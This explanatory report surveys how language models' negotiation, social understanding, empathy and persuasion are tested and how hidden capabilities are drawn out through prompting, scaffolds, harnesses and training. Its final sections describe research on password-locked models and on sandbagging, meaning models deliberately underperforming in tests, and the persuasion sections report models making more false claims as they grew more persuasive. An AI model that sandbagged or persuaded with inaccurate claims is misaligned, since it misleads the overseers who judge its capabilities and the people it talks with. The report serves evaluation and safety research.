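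Before each negotiation, the program draws three characteristics that the model cannot see: the worst price it will accept, how urgently it wants a deal, and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed formulas, with some randomness, then determine every move. A counter-offer goes part of the way from the program's last price to its limit:

next price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + random noise

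The fraction λ is larger if the program is in a hurry or conciliatory and smaller if it is aggressive. Suppose the program is selling, its limit is $40 and it has just asked for $60. If λ is 0.2, it moves about a fifth of the way to its limit and asks for about $56. The program is more likely to accept when the model's offer is better or the deadline is closer. GPT-5.2 then puts the move into words but cannot change it.

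Zhang and colleagues built six versions of the program. Four combine a strong or weak reaction to the model's behaviour with a tone that does or does not reveal the program's stance. The fifth makes noisy offers, and the sixth bargains hard. Each version appears in three kinds of case: ordinary ones, ones where the program is under more time pressure, and ones where no price suits both sides. Every model plays the same 1,800 negotiations, 100 for each combination of version and case, divided equally between buying and selling and between opening and responding.

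Since the rules are known, the researchers can also calculate how well an ideal player would do. This player knows how the program works and draws its characteristics. After every move, the player updates its estimate of those characteristics and chooses the move with the highest expected gain. It is ideal only against this program and might do badly against a person.

The researchers tested 13 models, each at its highest reasoning setting if it had one. The table covers cases where a deal was possible. The overall share of the surplus is the deal rate times the share in completed deals, and its margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points.

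| Model | Deal rate | Share of surplus in deals | Overall share | Percentage of ideal player's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% | 63.3% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
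| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 98.2% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 61.4% | 59.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 42.7% |

Every model except GPT-4o mini, which is much older and smaller, closed at least 95% of the possible deals. The fixed rule in the last row closed 99.9% by moving 30% of the way to its own limit with each offer. A model can get a deal from this program by doing little more than continuing to concede, so the deal rate doesn't distinguish between models that do this. Doubao has the highest deal rate of the 13 models but the second-lowest share of the surplus. GLM-5.1 loses the most deals of the strong models but gets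 the most from those it closes.

The models also differed little in the cases with no acceptable price. Twelve of the 13 never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6 Plus agreed to one in 0.17% of these cases.

To find out why models fall short of the ideal player, Zhang and colleagues gave them the missing information. In one condition, a model received the correct probabilities for the program's hidden characteristics, and in another, the characteristics themselves. Even with the characteristics revealed, 98% of GPT-4o mini's shortfall remained, so its main problem was using the information it had. For Claude Opus 4.6, poor estimates accounted for 18% of the shortfall and unavoidable uncertainty for 53%. The remaining 29% persisted even when the model received the characteristics.

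All 13 models also did worse when the program's tone gave reliable clues to its stance, losing about 1 to 6 percentage points of the surplus. According to the researchers, warm messages led models to concede too much.

The models ranked in a similar order when the researchers took prices from 831 Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eleven models. But haggling over one price tests only value claiming. The program's formulas use the model's prices and concessions but not its arguments, so a persuasive message makes no difference.

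### Good deals that come late

Tests can also compare a model's play with an equilibrium. In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, each side's strategy is the best response to the other's, and each side updates its beliefs about hidden facts from the moves it sees. The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with an equilibrium of this kind. A buyer who knows whether demand will be high or low negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who doesn't. They have up to ten rounds, and both know how much value each side loses with every round of delay.

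In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time overall, and 96.8% of the time in the weakest tier. Their contracts produced 95.4% of the largest possible surplus before any deduction for delay. After that deduction, only 66.2% was left, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

The models took 2.98 rounds on average, while the equilibrium players took 1.25. If a side keeps 90% of the value from one round to the next, a deal in round three is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the same deal in round one. In the harshest conditions, one side kept 40% per round, so a deal in round three was worth 16% of its round-one value to that side.

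Deducting for delay also changes which models score well. The companies' flagship models got 98.9% of the surplus before the deduction and the weakest tier got 91.0%, but both had about 65% after it. Flagships took longer because they went through more proposals. Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7% to 50.8%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was just as efficient before the deduction and much quicker, ended at 79.3%.

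Whether this is bad bargaining depends on how much is lost with each extra round. Two models can exchange offers in seconds, and the researchers describe their deduction for delay as a stress test. Extra rounds would be a real expense for a firm whose managers must approve every offer. In the experiment, the models' instructions stated the deduction, so by taking three rounds the models at least failed to pursue their goal.

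Total surplus also doesn't show whether one side accepted a deal it should have refused, because the money that side loses goes to the other side. Models in the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, despite an instruction to reject them. This happened in 0.6% of negotiations in the middle tier and never among the flagships.

### Why a score belongs to a pair

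A model negotiates with a copy of itself in *mirror-play* and with a different model in *cross-play*. Mirror-play takes few resources and can show whether a model creates value, but it is almost useless for measuring how well the model claims value. If price is the only issue and the tester averages over both roles, the model gets exactly half the surplus in every completed deal, however well it bargains.

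Comparing the buyer and seller roles in mirror-play helps only a little, because a high buyer's share can come from tough buying or weak selling. In the supply-chain study, the buyer's share averaged 70% for Qwen models, 50% for Gemini models and 40% for OpenAI models. Cross-play between flagship models suggested that Qwen's result came from weak selling, as Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' models.

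How often a model reaches agreement also depends on its counterpart. When Davidson and colleagues had models bargain over one distributive issue, Claude 2 reached agreement with a copy of itself in 88% of games but with other models in only 55%. In games between different models, GPT-3.5 got the best results, ahead of the more capable GPT-4.

A weak counterpart can even make a stronger model negotiate worse. In one game that Bianchi and colleagues describe, GPT-4 offered an even split of the $100, and GPT-3.5 replied with a trade that was impossible under the rules. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice and ended up offering most of its money.

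Each score is therefore a result for one model in one role against one counterpart. A leaderboard averages many such scores, so its ranking can change when the pool of opponents changes. In the re-run by Ríos and colleagues, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged more than $83 of the $100 when it proposed the split to GPT-4.1 mini. Adding more opponents like GPT-4.1 mini to the pool would raise the average of any model able to exploit them.

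Scripted counterparts such as the TERMS-Bench program apply the same rules to every model, and a tester can repeat the test years later, but they respond only to what their designers anticipated. A language model can react to an argument or a bluff, but it has its own habits and errors, and its developer may withdraw it. Some tests, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, add human counterparts to mirror-play and cross-play. Testing with people is slower and more expensive, and people adapt to the machine. The supply-chain researchers left people out partly to keep this adaptation from affecting their results. A firm that wants a model to bargain with its human suppliers would need a test that includes that adaptation.

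## How are social understanding, empathy and persuasion tested?

Testers can score a negotiation over price by the price agreed. Comforting a colleague or changing a voter's mind produces no such number, so testers rely on an answer key, a judge who reads the conversation, or a measured change in a real person. The tests also differ in how much they guide the model. A multiple-choice question specifies exactly what to work out, while in a role-played conversation the model has a goal and must decide how to pursue it.

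### Stories about false beliefs

*Theory of mind* is the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and know. Psychologists test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" has missed that Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. Most research on theory of mind in machines has used stories like this, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers.

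In one of the psychologist Michal Kosinski's stories, a bag of popcorn has a label that says "chocolate". Sam can't see inside and reads the label. When GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Kosinski reported that the model got 93% of such tasks right, about as many as a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

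The model might have learned the usual answer to a familiar kind of story. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) checked this by changing the stories so that the usual answer was wrong. He also used a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
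|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it is popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam packed the popcorn and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

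Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. A machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the easy answers, so nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplying.

This is a good argument against crediting GPT-3.5 with a general skill, but it doesn't identify what the model lacked. Ullman accepts that some errors may come from misunderstanding the scene, or words like "in" and "on". The answers were also unstable. With the transparent bag, a differently worded question about what Sam loves eating got the right answer, popcorn, at 58%. An earlier version of his paper had reported a failure on that question too, which he traced to an accidental double space in the story.

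GPT-4 later outperformed children aged seven to ten on simple false-belief stories, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a broader study in which Strachan and colleagues compared three models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did at least as well as them on irony and hints. It did worse only at recognising a *faux pas*, where someone says something tactless without realising it. Rewording could still make it fail on harder stories about what one character thinks another believes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that the older tests were probably in its training data.

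These models are all old, so their errors are weak evidence about current ones. Ullman's method is still useful, because a model that has only learned the usual answer will get the altered story wrong.

Each story ends with a direct question about one person's belief. Testing one component of a skill this way is called *directed probing*. A model that keeps answering correctly when the story changes can work out a person's belief when asked. The test doesn't measure whether the model also does this unasked while haggling over a price.

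### Choosing the best reply

In tests of emotional intelligence, the test-taker has to identify what someone is feeling or choose what to do about it. For *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five published tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025. The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and each took every test ten times.

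In one item, a colleague you like tells you that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects. He starts crying, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The choices are to:

- listen until he is calmer, and perhaps arrive late
- cancel the meeting, take him for coffee and offer to help
- say you are sorry but the meeting matters, and suggest talking another day
- bring him to the meeting so that you can plan the handover together
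- cancel the meeting and start on the handover immediately

The next table gives the average scores. The human scores come from the studies that first validated the tests, and the guessing scores are calculated from the number of options and the scoring rules.

| What the test asks | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective action in an upsetting situation | 25% | 52% | 78% |
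| Which emotion someone feels, or its cause | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Which two emotions someone feels | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| How you would think about your own setback at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| What you would do about another person's emotion at work | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The example of the crying colleague comes from the test in the last row. Its answer key uses five styles of handling conflict, including accommodating the other person, compromising and competing, and each style is correct in four of the 20 items. Someone who always accommodated would score 20%. The models scored 75%, so they often chose a less accommodating reply when that was the correct answer, although models tend to concede too early when they bargain.

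The models' lead over people is less impressive than it looks. The last two tests ask people what they *would* think or do, and an honest person may admit to brooding or avoiding a conflict. The models, according to Schlegel and colleagues, were told to choose the correct option. Those tests may therefore partly compare people's habits with the models' textbook knowledge. The significance tests also treat 60 runs from six models as 60 separate test-takers, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

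As well as recognising good answers, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, with answer keys. When 467 people took both an original test and its new version, the original and new versions were equally difficult on average. Other participants judged that 88% of the new scenarios were not close copies of any original.

*Situational judgement tests*, which employers use to select staff, apply the same format to conduct at work. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) found that models can beat people at these tests too. In Britain, one such test helps to shortlist doctors for training in general practice, psychiatry and other specialties. Because candidates now prepare for it with language models, *Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) tried six models on the test's official 22-item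 practice paper.

When a test lists possible replies, the list shows the model that the situation calls for a social decision and includes a good reply that the model might never have thought of. In an ordinary conversation, a user might write, "They let me go today. Can you fix my CV?" A model that scores 75% on the workplace test might respond to the news about the job, or it might just return a tidier CV. The score shows that the model has the knowledge for a considerate reply, which is one part of a latent capability, but it doesn't measure how the model responds by default in conversation.

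### Role-played conversations

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removed the list. It is a test environment in which two players, each a model or a person, play characters with personalities, secrets and private goals. In one scenario, a chair is on sale for $100. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90, but neither knows the other's goal. Other scenarios involve persuading a friend to confess or agreeing on what music to play. On each turn a player can speak, make a gesture, act, do nothing or leave, and the episode ends after at most 20 turns.

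The researchers combined 90 scenarios and 40 characters to make 450 tasks. A judge then rated each player on seven dimensions. To find out whether GPT-4 could be the judge, they also had people rate 200 of the episodes. The last two columns show how closely GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates | Model playing | Person playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
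| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the player achieved its goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Finances | −5 to 5 | Material gain or loss | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it acted naturally and in character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important | 0.33 | 0.19 |
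| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away a secret | 0.22 | – |

GPT-4's ratings account for about half of the variation in the human ratings for goals, but only about 5% for secrets. The secrets figure may be low partly because models rarely gave secrets away, which left little variation to account for. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately, and when GPT-4 differed from them it usually gave the higher score. GPT-4 was therefore a usable judge of whether a model reached its goal, but a poor judge of whether it kept a secret. A newer model used as a judge would need its own comparison with human raters, and model judges also have faults other than disagreeing with people.

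The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores, which can hide where models differ. GPT-4 scored 9.28 for believability and 7.62 for achieving its goal, while GPT-3.5 scored 9.15 and 6.45. Believability makes up about two fifths of GPT-4's total but barely separates the two models.

Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4 with people on 20 difficult tasks. GPT-4 scored 4.85 for achieving its goal with human partners, while people scored 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. As a buyer with a target of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened at exactly $454, so any haggling pushed the price above its target. A person with the same task opened at $400. GPT-4 also tended to propose compromises where people held out for what they wanted. The researchers chose these 20 tasks because GPT-4 could do badly on them, so the result points to real weaknesses but can't establish that people were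 better across all 90 scenarios.

These scores measure something close to GPT-4's default behavior. The model got much the same information as the human players and was not asked to plan or reason first. The researchers left other prompting methods for later work. But the prompt stated the goal, which users often leave out when they chat with an assistant.

One extension of SOTOPIA, *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), put the same characters through a series of episodes and scored them only on goal completion and believability. With a simple memory module, the models' goal scores fell as the episodes went on, while people's stayed steady. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* interprets this as a lack of social intelligence. But the decline could partly reflect how the memory module, which is scaffolding around the model, stored earlier episodes.

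Other researchers have used the SOTOPIA environment to train models. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings as the training signal, so a model could improve its score by learning what GPT-4 rates highly. *SOTOPIA-π* also collected human ratings, which can help check for this. It is also unclear how far any gains carry over to other tests. According to *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), three earlier training methods had been tested only on SOTOPIA and its hard subset.

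### What makes a model persuasive

Researchers can measure persuasion without a judge by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. The conversations covered 707 political issues and used 19 models, from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

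Each participant rated how much they agreed with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers varied the models' size, prompts and training separately. Effects on persuasion are in points on the 100-point scale, and effects on accuracy are changes in the percentage of accurate claims.

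| What changed | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training, with the same post-training | +1.8 | Larger models were more accurate |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
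| Choosing open models' replies with a reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.4 | – |

Size had no reliable effect among models whose developers had post-trained them in different ways. The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them presumably comes from changes OpenAI made in post-training.

The prompting results correspond to an elicitation gap. With a plain instruction to be as persuasive as they could, models shifted opinions by 8.3 points. The best of the seven other prompts told them to provide plenty of facts and evidence, and it raised the shift to 10.6 points. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction. These were appealing to the listener's moral values and *deep canvassing*, which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing.

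Hackenburg and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a model that scores replies, on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. The researchers class the method as post-training, but it did not change the small model's parameters. The small model could already write the more persuasive replies but didn't reliably produce them first, so the writing was a latent capability. The skill of picking the right reply came from the reward model.

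Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim, but they often contained more false claims too. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4o checked the claims using web search, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

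The false claims seem to have been a side effect of making the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

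### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's four preregistered experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The June 2026 preprint has since been revised to include a follow-up survey from September.

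In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with a model or a human persuader, without being told which. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The next table gives the effects in points, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

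| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant. The last row compares them only with the AI in the same experiment, which led by 6.0 points before the coaching.

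Every model in these three experiments had the facts-and-evidence instruction that worked best in 2025. No group had a plain instruction, so the results show what the models can do with one good prompt, not what they do by default. It is fair to compare them with people at their best, because the debaters also had preparation and strong incentives. But the experiments didn't test how persuasive the same models are when a user just asks for an argument, or whether they try to persuade people without being asked.

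Much of the AI's lead came from writing longer replies faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested models limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The difference between these models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Matching coached debating champions at their own pace is still strong evidence of persuasive skill, but the extra 4 points depend on a medium in which one side can send long replies almost instantly.

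The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Claude was told to explain what donations achieve in practice, a strategy that had worked in earlier research. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The stakes were small, and the canvassers had to type to strangers who had signed up for a paid survey.

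Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. Among people who answered again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the donation participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

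## How can a hidden skill be drawn out of a model?

In the British persuasion experiments, models were more persuasive when they were told to use facts and evidence, and when software chose their replies from a dozen or more candidates. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from Britain's AI Security Institute, elicitation methods like these can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would.

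The table lists the main methods, roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. The seller is the invented one from earlier sections, who should not accept less than $40.

| Method | What it changes | For the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | What the model takes the task to be | "Get the highest price you can. If the buyer won't go above $40, walk away." |
| Role | The character the model plays | "You have sold used furniture for thirty years." |
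| Worked examples | The text that the model continues | Transcripts of three good sales come before the conversation |
| Reasoning first | What the model has written before it replies | The model privately estimates the buyer's limit |
| Repeated sampling | The number of attempts | The model answers the same offer ten times |
| Scaffold | The information and steps around each reply | Software logs every offer, asks for a plan and calculates what a deal is worth |
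| Activation changes | The model's internal numbers while it runs | Researchers shift them toward the pattern they saw during firm bargaining |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters, using demonstrations | The model trains on transcripts of skilled sellers |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's parameters, using scores | The model practises, and training makes the moves that earned high prices more likely |

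### Instructions, roles and examples

Guidelines for testers from METR (2024), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, list habits that lower a model's score without showing a lack of skill. These include waiting for someone's approval, giving up early and pursuing something other than the highest score. A clear goal stops the seller from aiming for a friendly agreement instead of a high price, and permission to walk away stops it from assuming it must make a deal.

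Giving a model a role can make a high opening price seem natural, but the model still has to work out what the price should be. Worked examples are more useful because they give it more information, but for the same reason the results are weaker evidence of skill. If all three sample sales open at $68, a model playing the seller may just copy that price with every buyer.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a prompt as reasonable if it doesn't effectively supply the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. The earlier instruction to refuse anything under $58 is closer to including the dictionary.

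A model that reasons before replying can build on what it has written. For example, if a buyer raises an offer from $45 to $52 after one refusal, the model might write "this buyer probably has room above $55" and then use that inference to choose a price. Many current models reason by default, so a tester who turns reasoning off to save money may accidentally create an elicitation gap.

### Ten attempts at one sale

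Since software picks each token partly at random, a model that usually fails may succeed now and then. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Fifty attempts bring it to 99.5%.

The formula can mislead when *p* is an average over different cases. If the seller has a 20% chance with half of the buyers and no chance with the rest, its average is still 10%. But ten attempts per buyer will succeed with only 45% of buyers, because extra attempts don't help with the half it has no chance with.

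Best-of-many scores make sense for programming problems, since a failed program leaves the problem as it was. But a buyer remembers earlier attempts, so if the seller offers to take $50 in its third attempt, the buyer won't pay $58 in the tenth. A tester can wipe a simulated buyer's memory after every attempt, but no seller could get the resulting score from a real person. That score is more relevant to fraud, because someone who writes to ten strangers gets ten first attempts and may need only one to work.

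The method can work in an ordinary negotiation if the software chooses a message before the buyer sees any of them. The model writes ten messages, a simulator predicts the buyer's response to each, and the software sends the most promising one. Triframe, a scaffold described in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), does something similar on computer tasks. Several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate them, and Triframe carries out only the highest-rated one.

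The result then also depends on the simulator. If ten candidates include a good message 65% of the time, and the simulator picks it in 70% of those cases, the seller sends a good message only 46% of the time. Some of any improvement also comes from the simulator, as some came from the reward model in the persuasion study. If the tester uses the same simulated buyer to choose the messages and to score the sale, the model has in effect been given the buyer's answers in advance.

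### Notes, plans and memory

A scaffold can keep a list of the other side's offers, prompt the model for a plan before each message, or calculate what a combination of salary and start date is worth. It is hard to predict how much this helps.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 tasks that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. In the first, the model acts, sees the result and acts again in a loop. In the second, it writes a plan and then carries it out. The third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Among the three Claude models, the strongest gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would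 depend less on the scaffold.

The 28-point difference excludes attempts that a software fault spoiled. If those attempts count as failures, the difference is 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so planning may not explain the whole difference.

A more elaborate scaffold can also make no difference. METR rates tasks by how long they take a human, and measures the length of task that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. It used this measure to compare its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 did significantly better with its maker's product. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs by offering further help.

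In September 2026, a change of harness made a large difference to a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's new flagship model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when the conversation gets long.

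| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In the Standard harness, a little reasoning was worse than none, possibly because a model with its reasoning turned off writes its reasoning in the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

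OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after the company made the same two changes. Before that, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

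Either score could count as Astra's default. The Standard harness treats all models alike, as a fair comparison requires, but OpenAI uses the other settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so most of its customers ordinarily use those. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, which is a good reason to credit the higher score to Astra. When ARC Prize also gave Astra a place to run its own code, it described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

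Scores from the two harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the site's earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the other one. A comparison of two models as negotiators could go wrong in the same way if only one of them could recall its earlier reasoning, such as why it had concluded ten messages before that the buyer had more money.

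### Changing the model itself

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can record these when the model bargains firmly and when it bargains softly, then find the direction in which the two sets differ. During a new sale, they can push the activations along that direction. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged but requires access to its internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

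Fine-tuning continues a model's training. In supervised fine-tuning, each demonstration slightly changes the parameters to make similar text more likely, so the method needs someone who can bargain well enough to provide the demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts. The seller might negotiate thousands of times, and training would reinforce whatever came before the best prices. If the seller never makes a good move, training has nothing to reinforce. Either kind of training may also teach the model a new skill instead of revealing a hidden one.

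### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

A higher score after elicitation doesn't show how much skill is still hidden. Researchers therefore need to test elicitation methods on models whose best performance they already know.

Greenblatt and colleagues made such models in 2024. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to restore its performance without using the password. A natural measure of success is

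recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a locked seller got $50, or $64 with the password, and fine-tuning brought it to $61, recovery would be 11/14, or 79%.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Explanations of code mistakes improved quickly but never became as good as those the model gave with the password.

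The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often well below its own best, no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on. A bargaining model trained on transcripts of mediocre sellers might likewise perform below its full ability.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding skill. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct solution.

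Later studies used the term *sandbagging* for a model performing below its ability in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team had to find those two. The second team spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly.

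Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The team still did badly at telling sandbagging models from honest ones, because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. A jump in score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging.

The demonstration also had to come from a task on which the model was underperforming. Training the sandbagging models on tasks where they were already doing their best did not remove the underperformance elsewhere. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, while training on a subject they had never locked did little.

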